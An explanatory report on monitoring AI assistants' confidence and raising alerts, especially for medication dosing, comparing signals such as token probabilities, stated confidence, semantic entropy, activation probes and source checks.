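# Monitoring an AI assistant's confidence and raising alerts in medicine and finance

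## What does it mean to monitor an AI assistant's confidence?

Confidence monitoring means estimating how likely each of an AI assistant's answers is to be wrong, and warning someone or withholding the answer when that likelihood is high. The assistants run on large language models, programs that generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The developer is the company that built the model, and the deployer is the organisation that uses the assistant, such as a hospital or a bank. AI is already widely used in medicine. Managed Healthcare Executive's *Overcoming the overconfidence problem* (2026) cites an American Medical Association survey in which 81% of American physicians used AI for tasks such as keeping up with the medical literature and writing discharge notes.

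The wording of an AI assistant's answer gives a reader little help in judging whether it is correct. Language models do not answer "I don't know" by default, according to *Can AI Say "I Don't Know"?*, DeBonis's profile of the critical-care pharmacist and AI researcher Andrea Sikora. An answer that recommends the wrong dose can therefore read exactly like a correct answer.

Suppose a ward pharmacist asks an assistant how to dose enoxaparin, a blood thinner, for a patient who weighs 60 kg and has severely impaired kidneys. The assistant answers 60 mg every 12 hours. That is the usual treatment dose, but a patient with kidneys this weak should get it only once a day. Monitoring software then computes (the next section explains how) a confidence signal, meaning any number meant to track how likely an answer is to be correct. The signal is 0.62. The hospital has set its threshold, the value below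 which the software raises an alert, at 0.70, so a notice appears beside the dose asking the pharmacist to check it. The pharmacist opens the dosing guide, finds the mistake and corrects the interval. The software logs the question, answer, signal, alert and correction.

The notice is a passive alert, which the pharmacist can ignore. The hospital could instead have used an interruptive alert, which requires an acknowledgement before work can go on. The assistant could also have declined to answer (abstention), or the software could have passed the case to a senior pharmacist or a stronger system (escalation). An alert does not guarantee that anyone checks the answer, because people pay less attention to alerts as they receive more of them, especially false or repeated ones (alert fatigue), and tend to accept a machine's output without enough checking (automation bias). A cautious deployer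 may start in shadow mode, where the monitor logs its alerts instead of showing them, and staff compare the log with what turned out to be true.

### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) gave the definition that later work commonly uses: of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, 80 should be right. They also argued that a doctor should take over when a diagnostic network's confidence is low.

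Discrimination is how well a signal ranks correct answers above wrong ones. The usual measure is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half (Grimbly, 2026, *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*). A random ranking gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

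A confidence signal can rank every correct answer above every wrong one and still give inaccurate percentages. Suppose an assistant gives ten answers, eight correct and two wrong, and the signal is 0.95 for each correct answer and 0.85 for each wrong one. The AUROC is 1.0 because the ranking is perfect, but the percentages are badly off because the answers marked 85% are all wrong. A hospital that trusted these percentages and set its alert threshold at 0.80 would get no alerts and miss both errors. A threshold of 0.90 would catch both with no false alarms.

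If all ten answers instead have a signal of 0.80 and eight are right, calibration is perfect, but any threshold flags either all of them or none, and the AUROC drops to 0.5. Something close to this happens in practice. Maximin Lange, who tests language models on medical cases, told Managed Healthcare Executive that a recommendation for a patient unlike any in a model's training data would carry the same score as one for a textbook case.

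In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) use a constant score of 0.6 to make the same point, and recommend that evaluations prioritize discrimination over calibration. This seems like the right first priority for alerts, because the ranking of answers determines which errors any threshold can catch. Wrong percentages are also easier to fix than a poor ranking. A deployer with a set of checked answers can fit a curve that converts the signal into better percentages, but Grimbly notes that a conversion that keeps the answers in the same order does not change the AUROC. Calibration still matters to anyone who chooses a threshold or reads the number on a screen.

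The standard summary of miscalibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Guo and colleagues sort the answers into bins by confidence, for example 0.8 to 0.9 and 0.9 to 1.0. For each bin they take the gap between average confidence and the share of answers that are right, ignoring its sign. Then they weight each gap by the bin's share of all answers and add up the results:

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

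In this formula, n is the total number of answers, Bₘ is the set of answers in bin m, |Bₘ| is the number of answers in that set, and acc and conf are the bin's accuracy and average confidence. In the first ten-answer example, eight answers fall in the top bin, with a gap of 0.05, and two fall in the bin below, with a gap of 0.85. The ECE, which would ideally be zero, is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.85 = 0.21.

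*Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) explains that the weights keep a nearly empty bin from dominating the total. They can also mask a large error in a small bin, and for risk-averse uses the same text suggests the maximum calibration error, which is the gap in the worst bin (0.85 in the example). A low overall ECE can also mask poor calibration on a whole group of questions. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an audit of models that return typed decisions, reports an ECE of 0.045 for one model across all its Portuguese questions but 0.312 on those in a date-and-time category. Similarly, a dosing assistant's confidence could be well calibrated overall but far off on doses for infants.

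Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Fails*, measured the calibration of five models on 500 questions from Indian medical entrance examinations, asking each model to state its confidence. The stated confidence of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, averaged 91%, but it got 78% of the questions right. GPT-5's averaged 81%, and it got 83% right. GPT-5 was still not perfectly calibrated. Its ECE was 0.040, about twice the gap between its averages, because the ECE adds up the errors from overconfident and underconfident bins, which offset each other in the averages.

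Two signals with a similar ECE can still differ in usefulness. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an ECE of 0.036 for confidence that a model stated in words and 0.043 for a signal based on consensus in the model's behaviour, a difference that could be due to chance. But the consensus signal had more than twice the resolution, meaning that accuracy differed much more between its high-scoring and low-scoring answers. The comparison is rough because the signals covered partly different questions. Published results often leave out calibration. Earlier work on semantic uncertainty, a family of signals that compare the meanings of several answers, mostly measured ranking, according to *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026). AUROC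 measures only ranking, so a hospital can't use it to check whether answers given 90% confidence are correct 90% of the time.

### Counting alerts and errors

Once the deployer sets a threshold, every answer falls into one of four groups, depending on whether it is wrong and whether the monitor raises an alert. Suppose the assistant gives 1,000 answers a day and 50 are wrong. The base rate, the share of answers that are wrong before any monitoring, is then 5%. The monitor raises an alert on 40 of the wrong answers and 95 of the correct ones.

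| | Wrong answers | Correct answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 40 | 95 (false alarms) | 135 |
| No alert | 10 (missed errors) | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of wrong answers that trigger an alert. Here the monitor flags 40 of 50 wrong answers, a sensitivity of 80%, and misses the other 10. It also flags 95 correct answers, or 10% of all correct answers, and these are false alarms. The positive predictive value is the share of alerts that point to a real error, which is 40 of 135, or about 30%.

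The positive predictive value is only 30% because correct answers outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1. The monitor catches four in five errors and wrongly flags only one in ten correct answers, but those false alarms still outnumber all the errors together. The same monitor would have a different positive predictive value at a different base rate, which matters a good deal when a deployer chooses a threshold.

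In the table's example, the pharmacists receive 135 alerts a day, and about 70% of them are on correct answers. The alerts are still informative, because answers with an alert are wrong 30% of the time, compared with about 1.2% for answers without one. If the hospital withheld every answer with an alert, selective risk (the error rate among the answers the assistant does give) would fall from 5% to about 1.2%, but coverage (the share of questions it answers) would fall to 86.5% and the pharmacists would no longer receive 95 correct answers a day.

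Overall accuracy is a poor way to judge a monitor. This one classifies 895 of the 1,000 answers correctly, but a monitor that never raised an alert would classify 950 correctly and catch no errors.

The "No alert" row is also much harder for the hospital to fill in than the row above it. Staff look at flagged answers anyway, so they soon learn which alerts were false. To find missed errors, someone has to check answers that raised no alert, about 87 of them for each error on these numbers. Some missed errors have very high confidence. In *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, one model made 6 errors among 819 Portuguese answers with confidence of 0.97 or more. An error rate under 1% is acceptable for scores that high, but none of the six errors would raise an alert at a threshold of 0.70, or even 0.95.

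These invented figures assume a fairly good monitor. If we treat the alert as a signal with only two values, flagged and unflagged, its AUROC is 0.85. Yona and colleagues reviewed published results on realistic factual questions and found that AUROCs cluster between 0.70 and 0.85, so a typical monitor would miss more errors, raise more false alarms, or both.

### Three kinds of alert

The pharmacist's notice was about the assistant's own doubt. The confidence signal for the dose was low, and the warning went to the person about to use that dose.

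Hospitals can also have an assistant check people's work. If a doctor orders enoxaparin twice a day for the same patient, the assistant may warn that the interval looks wrong. Such a warning can come with very high confidence and still be mistaken. Here the errors to count are the doctor's, so the base rate is the share of orders that are wrong, and a false alarm is a warning about a correct order. A deployer can also compute a confidence signal for the warning and withhold the warning if the signal is low. But evidence that an assistant's warnings reduce doctors' mistakes doesn't show that low-confidence notices catch the assistant's own mistakes, so readers of trial results need to know which the researchers tested.

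An alert to the operations team concerns the assistant's overall performance. For example, pharmacists might have corrected 9% of answers last week, when they usually correct 5%. The cause may be drift, a change over time in the inputs, the model or the users that makes old measurements of performance wrong. The correction rate can rise without any single dose looking doubtful, and there may be nothing for the pharmacists on the ward to do. The team also has to allow for chance. With 1,000 answers a day and a steady 5% error rate, the daily number of errors typically varies by about 7 either side of 50, if the errors are independent, so a day with 57 errors doesn't justify an alert.

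### What a deployer can reach

A deployer that rents a model over the internet controls the prompts and sees the outputs. It can ask the same question several times, reword it, or have another program grade the answer. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026), a survey of the field, calls methods that need only a model's outputs black-box. White-box methods use the model's internals, including its activations (the intermediate numbers it computes while producing an answer) and its parameters, and may involve retraining it. According to the survey, white-box methods are more precise and black-box methods are easier to deploy. For a closed commercial model, usually only the developer can see activations or change the training.

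Token probabilities, which show how likely the model rated each token it chose and the main alternatives, are a partial exception, but access to them has been shrinking. Google introduced them for Gemini models on its Vertex AI service in July 2025 (Dong, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, 2025). About a year later, the newest models no longer offered them. A developer asked whether this was a bug and was told on Google's forum that it was intended for all 3.x models (J_Kvt, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*).

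Other suppliers also restrict access to token probabilities. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove any request for them when reasoning (the working-out a model does before it answers) is switched on. Reasoning cannot be switched off in GPT-6 Astra, but it can in some smaller models, such as GPT-6 Luna. Anthropic's guide for developers who use its models through OpenAI's software kit lists the request as "ignored".

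Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents*, tested 27 methods of measuring uncertainty on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. They found that 13 of the methods could not run at all on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, because those companies' interfaces don't provide the signals the methods need. The task was clicking on the right part of a screen, but the same restriction applies to a question about a dose. A hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can use all of these signals.

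A deployer using a closed model can still monitor it from outside. In *Pinocchio*, Hayes, Pal and colleagues (2026) trained a separate model to estimate whether a response is correct without access to the internals of the model that wrote it. The monitor reached an AUROC of 0.862 on new responses from the seven models that had supplied its training data. A hospital would need pharmacists to check a sample of answers to its own dosing questions, including answers that raised no alert, to find out whether a monitor like this works on them.

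## Which signals can show that an answer may be wrong?

The pharmacist's alert was based on a signal of 0.62, which a hospital could have computed in several ways. Most of them measure how stable the model's answer is, for example by repeating the question and checking whether the answer stays the same. This works for errors that are close to guesswork, which Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) call confabulations in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. In their example, a model asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gives the right protein variant and sometimes a wrong one, although the instructions are identical.

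A model can also give the same wrong answer every time because its training text contained the mistake or left out an exception. A hospital usually needs evidence from outside the model, such as a dosing guide, to catch those errors.

### Token probabilities

A language model computes a probability for every token that could come next and then picks one. Software that receives the probabilities of the picked tokens can combine them into a score for the whole answer. Multiplying them gives the probability of the exact text, but the product shrinks with every token, so long answers get low scores whether or not they are right. Farquhar and colleagues instead average the logarithms, which is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the probabilities. They note that this correction has had some success in practice but has little theoretical justification.

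Suppose "60 mg every 12 hours" consists of five tokens with probabilities 0.99, 0.98, 0.95, 0.60 and 0.97. The product is 0.54 and the geometric mean is 0.88. If the software raises an alert below 0.70, the geometric mean doesn't trigger one, even though the mistaken "12" had a probability of only 0.60. Using the lowest probability in the answer would trigger an alert here, but Testoni and Calixto (2026) compared signals on clinical questions in *Mind the Gap* and found negligible differences between the average, the minimum and the maximum.

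Token probabilities take almost no extra computation because the model already produces them, but several suppliers of closed models no longer provide them. A deployer can instead run the finished answer through a separate open-weight model to compute each token's probability. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that this measures the second model's uncertainty, which can be misleading if the two models differ in knowledge or style.

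The score also depends on wording as well as facts. "Every 12 hours" and "twice a day" mean the same thing but split the probability between them, so an answer can score low when only the phrasing was uncertain. The score can also be too high when a model reasons before it answers. Each probability depends on the text already written, so once the model has settled on 12 hours in its reasoning, the final answer may repeat it with a probability close to 1. According to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), tuning a model on human feedback may worsen the calibration of its token probabilities, and the confidence it states in words can then be better calibrated than those probabilities.

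### Confidence the model states when asked

The simplest way to get a model's stated confidence is to ask for an answer and a number from 0 to 100 in the same response. A weakness of this method, according to *Probability is Not Enough* (2026), is that the model can focus on the answer it already prefers. Testoni and Calixto had the model answer first, then showed it the question and answer again and asked it to rate them.

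Another option is to ask the model to divide its confidence among several candidate answers. For the enoxaparin question, it might assign 60 mg every 12 hours a confidence of 0.55, 60 mg once a day 0.35, and "none of the above" 0.10. The numbers must add up to 1, so a high number for one dose leaves less for the others. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, compared this method with asking for a single confidence number, using four models and three sets of general questions. Dividing the confidence raised the average AUROC from 0.72 to 0.77 and lowered the average calibration error (ECE) from 0.23 to 0.14.

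Software can also convert the hedges in an answer to numbers, for example 0.3 for "I am not very sure". This did worst of the four ways of stating confidence that Wang and Zhang tried, perhaps partly because models and people use these words differently. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) reports that models often associate terms like "possible" with much lower uncertainty than people do. A conversion table based on human usage would therefore give inaccurate numbers, and a pharmacist who takes the word at face value might misjudge the model's confidence.

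In a related method, P(True), the model is given its own answer and asked whether it is true or false, and the probability of the token "True" is the signal. This requires token probabilities, which many closed models don't provide. Asking the model to state its confidence works with any model and adds a few tokens or one short call.

The main weakness of a stated confidence score is that it comes from the same model as the answer. If a model's training left out the kidney exception for enoxaparin, nothing in the model would lower its confidence in the usual dose. Wang and Zhang add that the score may reflect a learned style of communication and can change with the wording of the prompt. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* finds that prompting alone doesn't consistently remove overconfidence.

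### Agreement among repeated samples

Models usually pick tokens partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness. At a temperature above zero, the same question can produce different answers. Suppose the hospital's software sends the enoxaparin question to the model eight more times. Five answers give 60 mg every 12 hours, two give the correct dose of 60 mg once a day, and one gives 30 mg once a day. Five of the eight match the answer on the pharmacist's screen, so the signal is 5/8 = 0.625, about the value that triggered the alert.

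The software has to decide which answers match. Requiring identical text penalises paraphrases (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026, *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*). A common alternative turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its general meaning, and measures how close the lists are. But this measure may score "60 mg every 12 hours" and "60 mg every 24 hours" as almost the same, because they differ by only one number. Wang and Zhang got generally better results from a small language model that checks whether one answer implies or contradicts another. They suggest that correctness often depends on details such as dates and quantities, which a comparison of general meaning can miss.

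Generating eight extra answers costs roughly eight times as much as generating one. If they are generated at the same time, the added delay is about the time needed for the slowest answer plus the time to compare them. *UQLM* (2025), which describes an open-source toolkit from the American health company CVS Health, notes that sampling works with any model but increases delay and generation cost. The toolkit can also reword the question each time. In Wang and Zhang's test, rewording did about as well as the better methods that repeat the same question, so rewording alone is not an obvious improvement.

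Sampling several answers and comparing them can raise false alarms when a question has more than one good answer. *A Practical Guide to Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, by DNV, which certifies ships and industrial equipment, gives the example of inspecting offshore pipelines for corrosion. A model may suggest ultrasonic testing once and visual inspection the next time, and both can be valid. A question about which antibiotic to use could have the same problem.

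A more serious weakness of sampling is that it misses errors the model repeats every time. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) calls an error self-consistent if 15 further samples all repeat it. Among the Qwen and Llama models it tested, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more. If newer models follow the same pattern, sampling will miss a growing share of the errors that remain. A deployer also cannot draw up one list of problem questions for all models, because *The Detectability Gap* (2026) found that the same question can produce repeated errors in one model and not in another.

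### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy groups sampled answers by meaning and measures how spread out the groups are. Farquhar and colleagues compute it in three steps. They sample several answers, put two answers in the same group if each implies the other, and then calculate the entropy of the groups, a standard measure of spread. In the version that needs only text, the probability of a group is its share of the samples:

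SE = −Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ

Here pₖ is the share of answers in group k, and ln is the natural logarithm. The eight enoxaparin answers form three groups:

| Meaning | Answers | Share pₖ | −pₖ ln pₖ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 mg every 12 hours | 5 | 0.625 | 0.294 |
| 60 mg once a day | 2 | 0.250 | 0.347 |
| 30 mg once a day | 1 | 0.125 | 0.260 |
| Total | 8 | 1.000 | 0.900 |

When eight answers split by meaning into groups of 5, 2 and 1, the semantic entropy is 0.90. If all eight mean the same thing, there is one group with a share of 1, and the entropy is 0 because ln 1 = 0. The entropy is highest when no two answers agree, at ln 8 = 2.08. *HalluScan* (2026) divides by this maximum to get a score between 0 and 1, so the 5-2-1 split scores 0.43 and eight matching answers score 0. Subtracting these scores from 1 gives confidence signals of 0.57 and 1.

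Grouping by meaning matters because a model can phrase the same dose in many ways. If the eight answers all had different wording, an entropy based on exact text would be 2.08 whether they gave one dose or three. Entropy also uses more information than the share of answers in the largest group. That share is 0.625 for both a 5-3 split and a 5-1-1-1 split, but their entropies are 0.66 and 1.07.

The entropy is a single value for the whole question, though, so it is 0.90 whether the pharmacist sees the wrong dose from the group of five or the correct one from the group of two. A pharmacist who gets an alert based on it learns that the model's answers vary, but still has to find out which one is right.

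The grouping can go wrong. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a question about when a television service started. Some answers gave 1998 and others gave 1 October 1998. The software put these in different groups because the year doesn't imply the day, so it flagged them even though they agreed. The same false alarm could occur if only some answers about a dose added "in the evening".

With so few samples, the answers can also agree by chance. If a model gives a different dose one time in ten, eight independent samples will all agree 43% of the time (0.9⁸), so an entropy of 0 doesn't show that the model would always give the same answer.

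Even a model that always gives the same answer can be wrong. In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) had a small open-weight model answer multiple-choice questions from medical licensing examinations eight times each. All eight answers agreed on 746 questions, and 100 of those unanimous answers (13.4%) were wrong. Semantic entropy is 0 for all 746, so no threshold on it can separate the 100 errors from the rest. The researchers then compared the reasons the model gave for each unanimous answer, since these might differ even when the answers agreed, but this helped only a little (AUROC 0.59).

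Tan and colleagues measured the same weakness on general knowledge and science questions. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 for inconsistent errors, but 0.36 to 0.54 for self-consistent ones. The AUROC can fall below 0.5 because self-consistent errors have close to the lowest possible entropy, while some correct answers vary and so have higher entropy.

Farquhar and colleagues sampled ten answers per question and compared each new answer with every existing group, in both directions. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) uses Bayesian statistics to estimate the entropy with less computation. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) skips the repeated sampling and predicts the entropy from the model's activations.

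### Probes on the model's activations

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations and estimates whether what the model is writing is wrong. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum to a probability:

p = σ(w · h + b)

In this formula, h is the list of activations for one token, w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The weights come from training on text in which someone has marked the errors.

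Marking the errors takes the most work. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) had a Claude model with web search look up the names, dates and citations in long answers and label those it couldn't confirm. A person who checked 50 labels agreed with 84% of them. In texts with planted errors, the model found 81% of the errors and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged items. A probe trained on such labels may learn some of their mistakes.

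The probes still did much better than semantic entropy on long medical answers. On HealthBench, a set of medical prompts held out of training, a linear probe on Llama 3.3 70B reached an AUROC of 0.87, against 0.60 for a version of semantic entropy adapted to long text. A probe that also makes small adjustments to the model reached 0.91. It caught 71% of the unsupported items while flagging 10% of the supported ones. Obeso and colleagues consider this insufficient for high-stakes use.

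A probe runs during the computation that produces the answer, so it adds almost no delay and can flag a word as it appears. But it needs the model's activations, which users of a closed model can't see. They can instead feed the finished text to an open-weight model and run the probe there, which takes one extra pass over the whole answer. When Obeso and colleagues used one open model's probe on another's text, the AUROC was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of what it was on the model's own text. *A Single Direction of Truth* (2025) also uses a second model, to distinguish statements that a source document supports from those it doesn't.

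A probe is trained to detect only the kind of error in its training data. Obeso and colleagues trained theirs to detect invented things, and they warn that many errors are instead wrong claims about how real things are related. In the enoxaparin answer, for example, the drug, the dose and the 12-hour interval all exist, but the interval is wrong for this patient. The probes also detected some errors in mathematics, which suggests that they learned something broader, but that is weak grounds for relying on them to check doses.

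Probes can also perform worse on unfamiliar questions. Farquhar and colleagues trained a simple probe to predict whether answers were correct, and it did worse on questions from a different dataset. A hospital would therefore want its own dosing questions in the training data. Probes also detect self-consistent errors less well than other errors, but the drop is much smaller than for semantic entropy. Tan and colleagues' probes had an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.86 on these errors when the training and test questions came from the same dataset.

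### A second model or an ensemble

A second model can grade the assistant's answer, or it can answer the question itself so that software can compare the two answers. Either way, the deployer needs only the text of the first answer. The check is more useful when the models make different mistakes. Tan and colleagues looked at questions on which Qwen2.5 14B repeated the same error in every sample. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of them.

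They then trained a probe on a second model and combined its score with the score from the first model's probe. For self-consistent errors by a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on science questions, the AUROC rose from 0.83 to 0.88 with the large Llama model as the second model. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model raised it to 0.85. Their results suggest choosing a large model from a different family, but a small one may be worth using because it costs less to run.

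An ensemble extends the idea to several models and treats disagreement among them as a warning, as with the five models that monitored one brain-scan AI. The models can also discuss the question before giving a final answer. Wang and Zhang tested a version that needs only one model, in which five copies with assigned roles answer and five others deliberate. Its average AUROC was 0.79, about the same as that of the better sampling methods. Wang and Zhang suggest that majority answers may influence the minority too much during the discussion and reinforce a wrong consensus. Recording each model's answer before it receives the others' therefore seems safer.

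Checking an answer with other models can take anything from one short grading call to a full set of answers from every model in the ensemble. If the second model comes from another supplier, the hospital also has to send that supplier the patient's details.

Agreement between models is weak evidence that an answer is correct if they all learned from the same outdated guideline. A weak checker can also flag correct answers because it lacks the knowledge to confirm them. Obeso and colleagues suggest this is why their probes did worse on text written by larger models.

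### Checks against retrieved sources

A source check splits an answer into claims, searches a trusted collection for relevant passages, and has a model judge whether each passage supports or contradicts the claim. For the enoxaparin answer, the software might find that the dosing guide gives a once-daily dose for kidney impairment and raise an alert, even if the model had repeated its error in all eight samples. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026), which sorts errors by their causes, calls comparison with external evidence the most direct way to detect errors caused by wrong knowledge, since a model can state such errors confidently and consistently.

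Checking claims by search can be slow and expensive. Obeso and colleagues note that one sentence may contain tens of claims, each needing several searches and model calls. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) adds that these checks depend heavily on search speed and on what the searched collection covers. A hospital can reduce the work by checking only doses and drug interactions against its own guide.

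The search can also return the wrong passage. If it finds the guide's general paragraph on enoxaparin, which supports 60 mg every 12 hours, the wrong dose passes the check. An outdated guide can have the same effect. If the search finds nothing, the answer may still be correct, so the deployer has to decide how to treat missing evidence. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes assistants that compose their answers from pre-approved sources, which makes it safer to refuse when the evidence is absent.

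Wang, Wang and Yang used retrieval differently, to test unanimous answers. Their software searched for documents that might contradict the answer, showed them to the model and asked the question eight more times. Across three sets of medical questions, the majority answer changed in 14% to 26.5% of cases where it had been wrong, and in 3.3% to 5.5% of cases where it had been right. The test therefore gives some information about whether a unanimous answer is wrong, which vote-based signals cannot provide. But it left roughly three quarters or more of the wrong answers unchanged, and on the licensing questions it took a median of 114 seconds, compared with 72 seconds to generate the answers.

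### Checks of the question

Suppose the pharmacist forgets to mention that the patient has poor kidney function. The model may answer 60 mg every 12 hours in all eight samples, a second model may agree, and the dosing guide supports it as the usual treatment dose. The answer is right for the question as written but wrong for the patient. Checking the question for missing details could catch this before the assistant answers.

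For a narrow task such as dosing, ordinary software can check the question or the patient's record for a fixed list of required facts, including weight and kidney function. For open questions, a model can judge what is missing. Wang, Wang and Yang describe MediQ, an earlier system that asks follow-up questions when it has too little information. Ambiguous wording needs similar treatment. DNV's example is "Is this pump operating safely?", whose answer depends on operating conditions and on a definition of safety that the question leaves out.

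Software can also estimate how unfamiliar a question is, for example by measuring how far its embedding lies from those of questions the hospital has already tested. Wang, Wang and Yang mention a medical assistant with a separately trained scorer for questions outside its scope. A hospital with a log of checked answers can also learn which kinds of question the assistant tends to answer wrongly. Wang and Zhang describe APRICOT, a method that groups similar questions, calculates the share of correct answers in each group, and trains a small model to predict that share from the question and answer.

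These checks usually take few resources, and they can save the resources that would go into an answer the assistant shouldn't give. But a complete and familiar question can still get a wrong answer, as the original enoxaparin question did. Checking that all required facts are present also won't reveal that a weight given as 60 kg should have been 90 kg.

### Long answers need a score for each claim

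Suppose a discharge summary contains 19 correct claims, each with a confidence of 0.98, and one wrong dose with a confidence of 0.30. The average confidence is 0.95, so a threshold of 0.70 on the average raises no alert. Applying the same threshold to each claim raises an alert for the dose, and the alert can point to the line that needs checking.

Bouchard and colleagues divide claim-level scoring into three stages. A language model splits the answer into short factual claims, the software scores each claim, and a final step combines the scores if the deployer wants a number for the whole answer. In the simplest scoring method, the software samples several additional full answers, a small model estimates how strongly each one implies the claim, and the average of these estimates is the claim's score. For example, if the estimates for a claim about a dose are 0.9, 0.2, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1 across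 five additional summaries, the claim's score is 0.30.

Farquhar and colleagues use a less direct method, because a new version of a paragraph may simply cover different facts. Their software turns each claim into questions that the claim would answer, has the model answer each question three more times, and computes the semantic entropy of the answers. With one question per claim, 20 claims would need 60 more short answers, and longer texts would need more. In Bouchard and colleagues' tests, the simpler method of comparing claims with whole sampled answers did as well as or better than more complex methods. They also found that scoring claims generally worked better than scoring sentences, which often contain several claims.

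When a monitor scores each claim separately, longer answers have more chances of a false alarm. If it wrongly flags 2% of correct claims, and these errors are independent of each other, then 33% of fully correct answers with 20 claims will have at least one alert (1 − 0.98²⁰). A threshold that suits short answers may therefore be too sensitive for long ones.

Bouchard and colleagues also found that removing low-scoring claims from an answer was highly effective at making the remaining text more factual. In medicine, though, a removed claim might be a warning that the patient needs. Scoring an answer's claims also can't reveal what the answer left out. Some methods pool the claims from all the sampled answers, so software could in principle use these methods to look for a warning that appears in most samples but not in the answer shown to the user.

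### What comparisons of the signals have found

An early study compared stated confidence, token probability and sample consistency on open-ended patient scenarios, using GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Llama 3. According to Testoni and Calixto's summary, sample consistency had the best discrimination and calibration, although its calibration was still not good. The models are now several generations old, and the questions covered only diagnosis and treatment.

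Testoni and Calixto ran a broader comparison of ten open-weight models on 1,810 questions from eleven clinical specialties. Semantic entropy with ten samples performed best overall, and it still worked well with the smallest model. Token probabilities and stated confidence were generally weaker, and reliability varied by specialty and question type. Wang, Wang and Yang found a similar ranking on licensing questions. The AUROC was 0.68 for the entropy of the sampled answers, 0.59 for stated confidence and 0.40 for token probability, which is worse than chance.

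Stated confidence did better in Wang and Zhang's comparison of 24 methods, which tested models including GPT-5-mini on general rather than medical questions. When the model divided its confidence among several candidate answers in a single response, the average AUROC was 0.77, about the same as semantic entropy with five samples (0.76). Repeating that request five times and combining the results raised it to 0.83. Part of the difference from the medical results may come from the prompt, since Testoni and Calixto asked for a single score. The models and questions also differed, and no method performed best in every setting.

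Wang and Zhang found that combinations of signals did well under most conditions. One of the simplest, BSDetector, gives 70% of the weight to agreement among samples and 30% to the model's own verdict on its answer, which counts as 1 for correct, 0.5 for not sure and 0 for incorrect. With agreement of 0.625, a verdict of "correct" produces 0.7 × 0.625 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.74. The pharmacist would then no longer get an alert at a threshold of 0.70, because the overconfident verdict raised the score above it despite the disagreement among the samples. A deployer that changes the signal has to set the threshold again.

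For doses, the most useful combination is probably one of signals that miss different errors. Semantic entropy and stated confidence both miss a mistake the model has learned firmly, so combining either one with a source check or a list of required facts should help more than combining the two with each other. The table gives the typical cost of each signal for one short answer.

| Signal | Access needed | Extra model calls | Typical blind spot |
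|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Token probabilities from the supplier, or an open-weight model | None | Errors written with high probability; differences in wording can cause false alarms |
| Stated confidence | Text only | None, or one short call | Mistakes the model has learned firmly; general overconfidence |
| Agreement among samples | Text only | About 5 to 10 answers, plus comparisons | The same error in every sample |
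| Semantic entropy | Text only | About 5 to 10 answers, plus comparisons of meaning | The same error in every sample; mistakes in grouping |
| Probe | Activations | None, or one pass through an open-weight model | Kinds of error and question missing from its training data |
| Second model or ensemble | Text only | One or more calls to other models | Errors the models share; correct answers a weak checker can't confirm |
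| Retrieved sources | Text and a trusted collection | One or more per claim, plus searches | Missing, outdated or irrelevant passages |
| Check of the question | The question, and ideally the patient's record | None, or one short call | Wrong answers to complete, familiar questions; wrong values in the input |

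## How well do confidence signals work on current models?

In most measurements from 2026, confidence signals rank answers better than chance, but the stated confidence percentages are too high. The results vary a lot with the model and the type of question. A signal that works well on exam questions can be nearly useless on difficult diagnoses.

### Medical examinations and diagnoses

*Jev in Medicine* (Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho, 2026) compared Jev, a model TypeSafe AI released in September 2026, with GPT-6 Sol, an OpenAI language model. Jev reads a case and a fixed list of options and returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. TypeSafe AI trained it so that these probabilities would match how often the options are right. The researchers asked GPT-6 Sol to state a probability for each option along with its answer.

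The tests used three main sets of questions. MetaMedQA has 1,373 questions in the style of the American medical licensing examination. PubMedQA has 500 questions that a model answers yes, no or maybe after reading a research abstract. DiagnosisArena has 915 difficult published cases, each with four possible diagnoses. The table gives GPT-6 Sol's results at its default level of reasoning.

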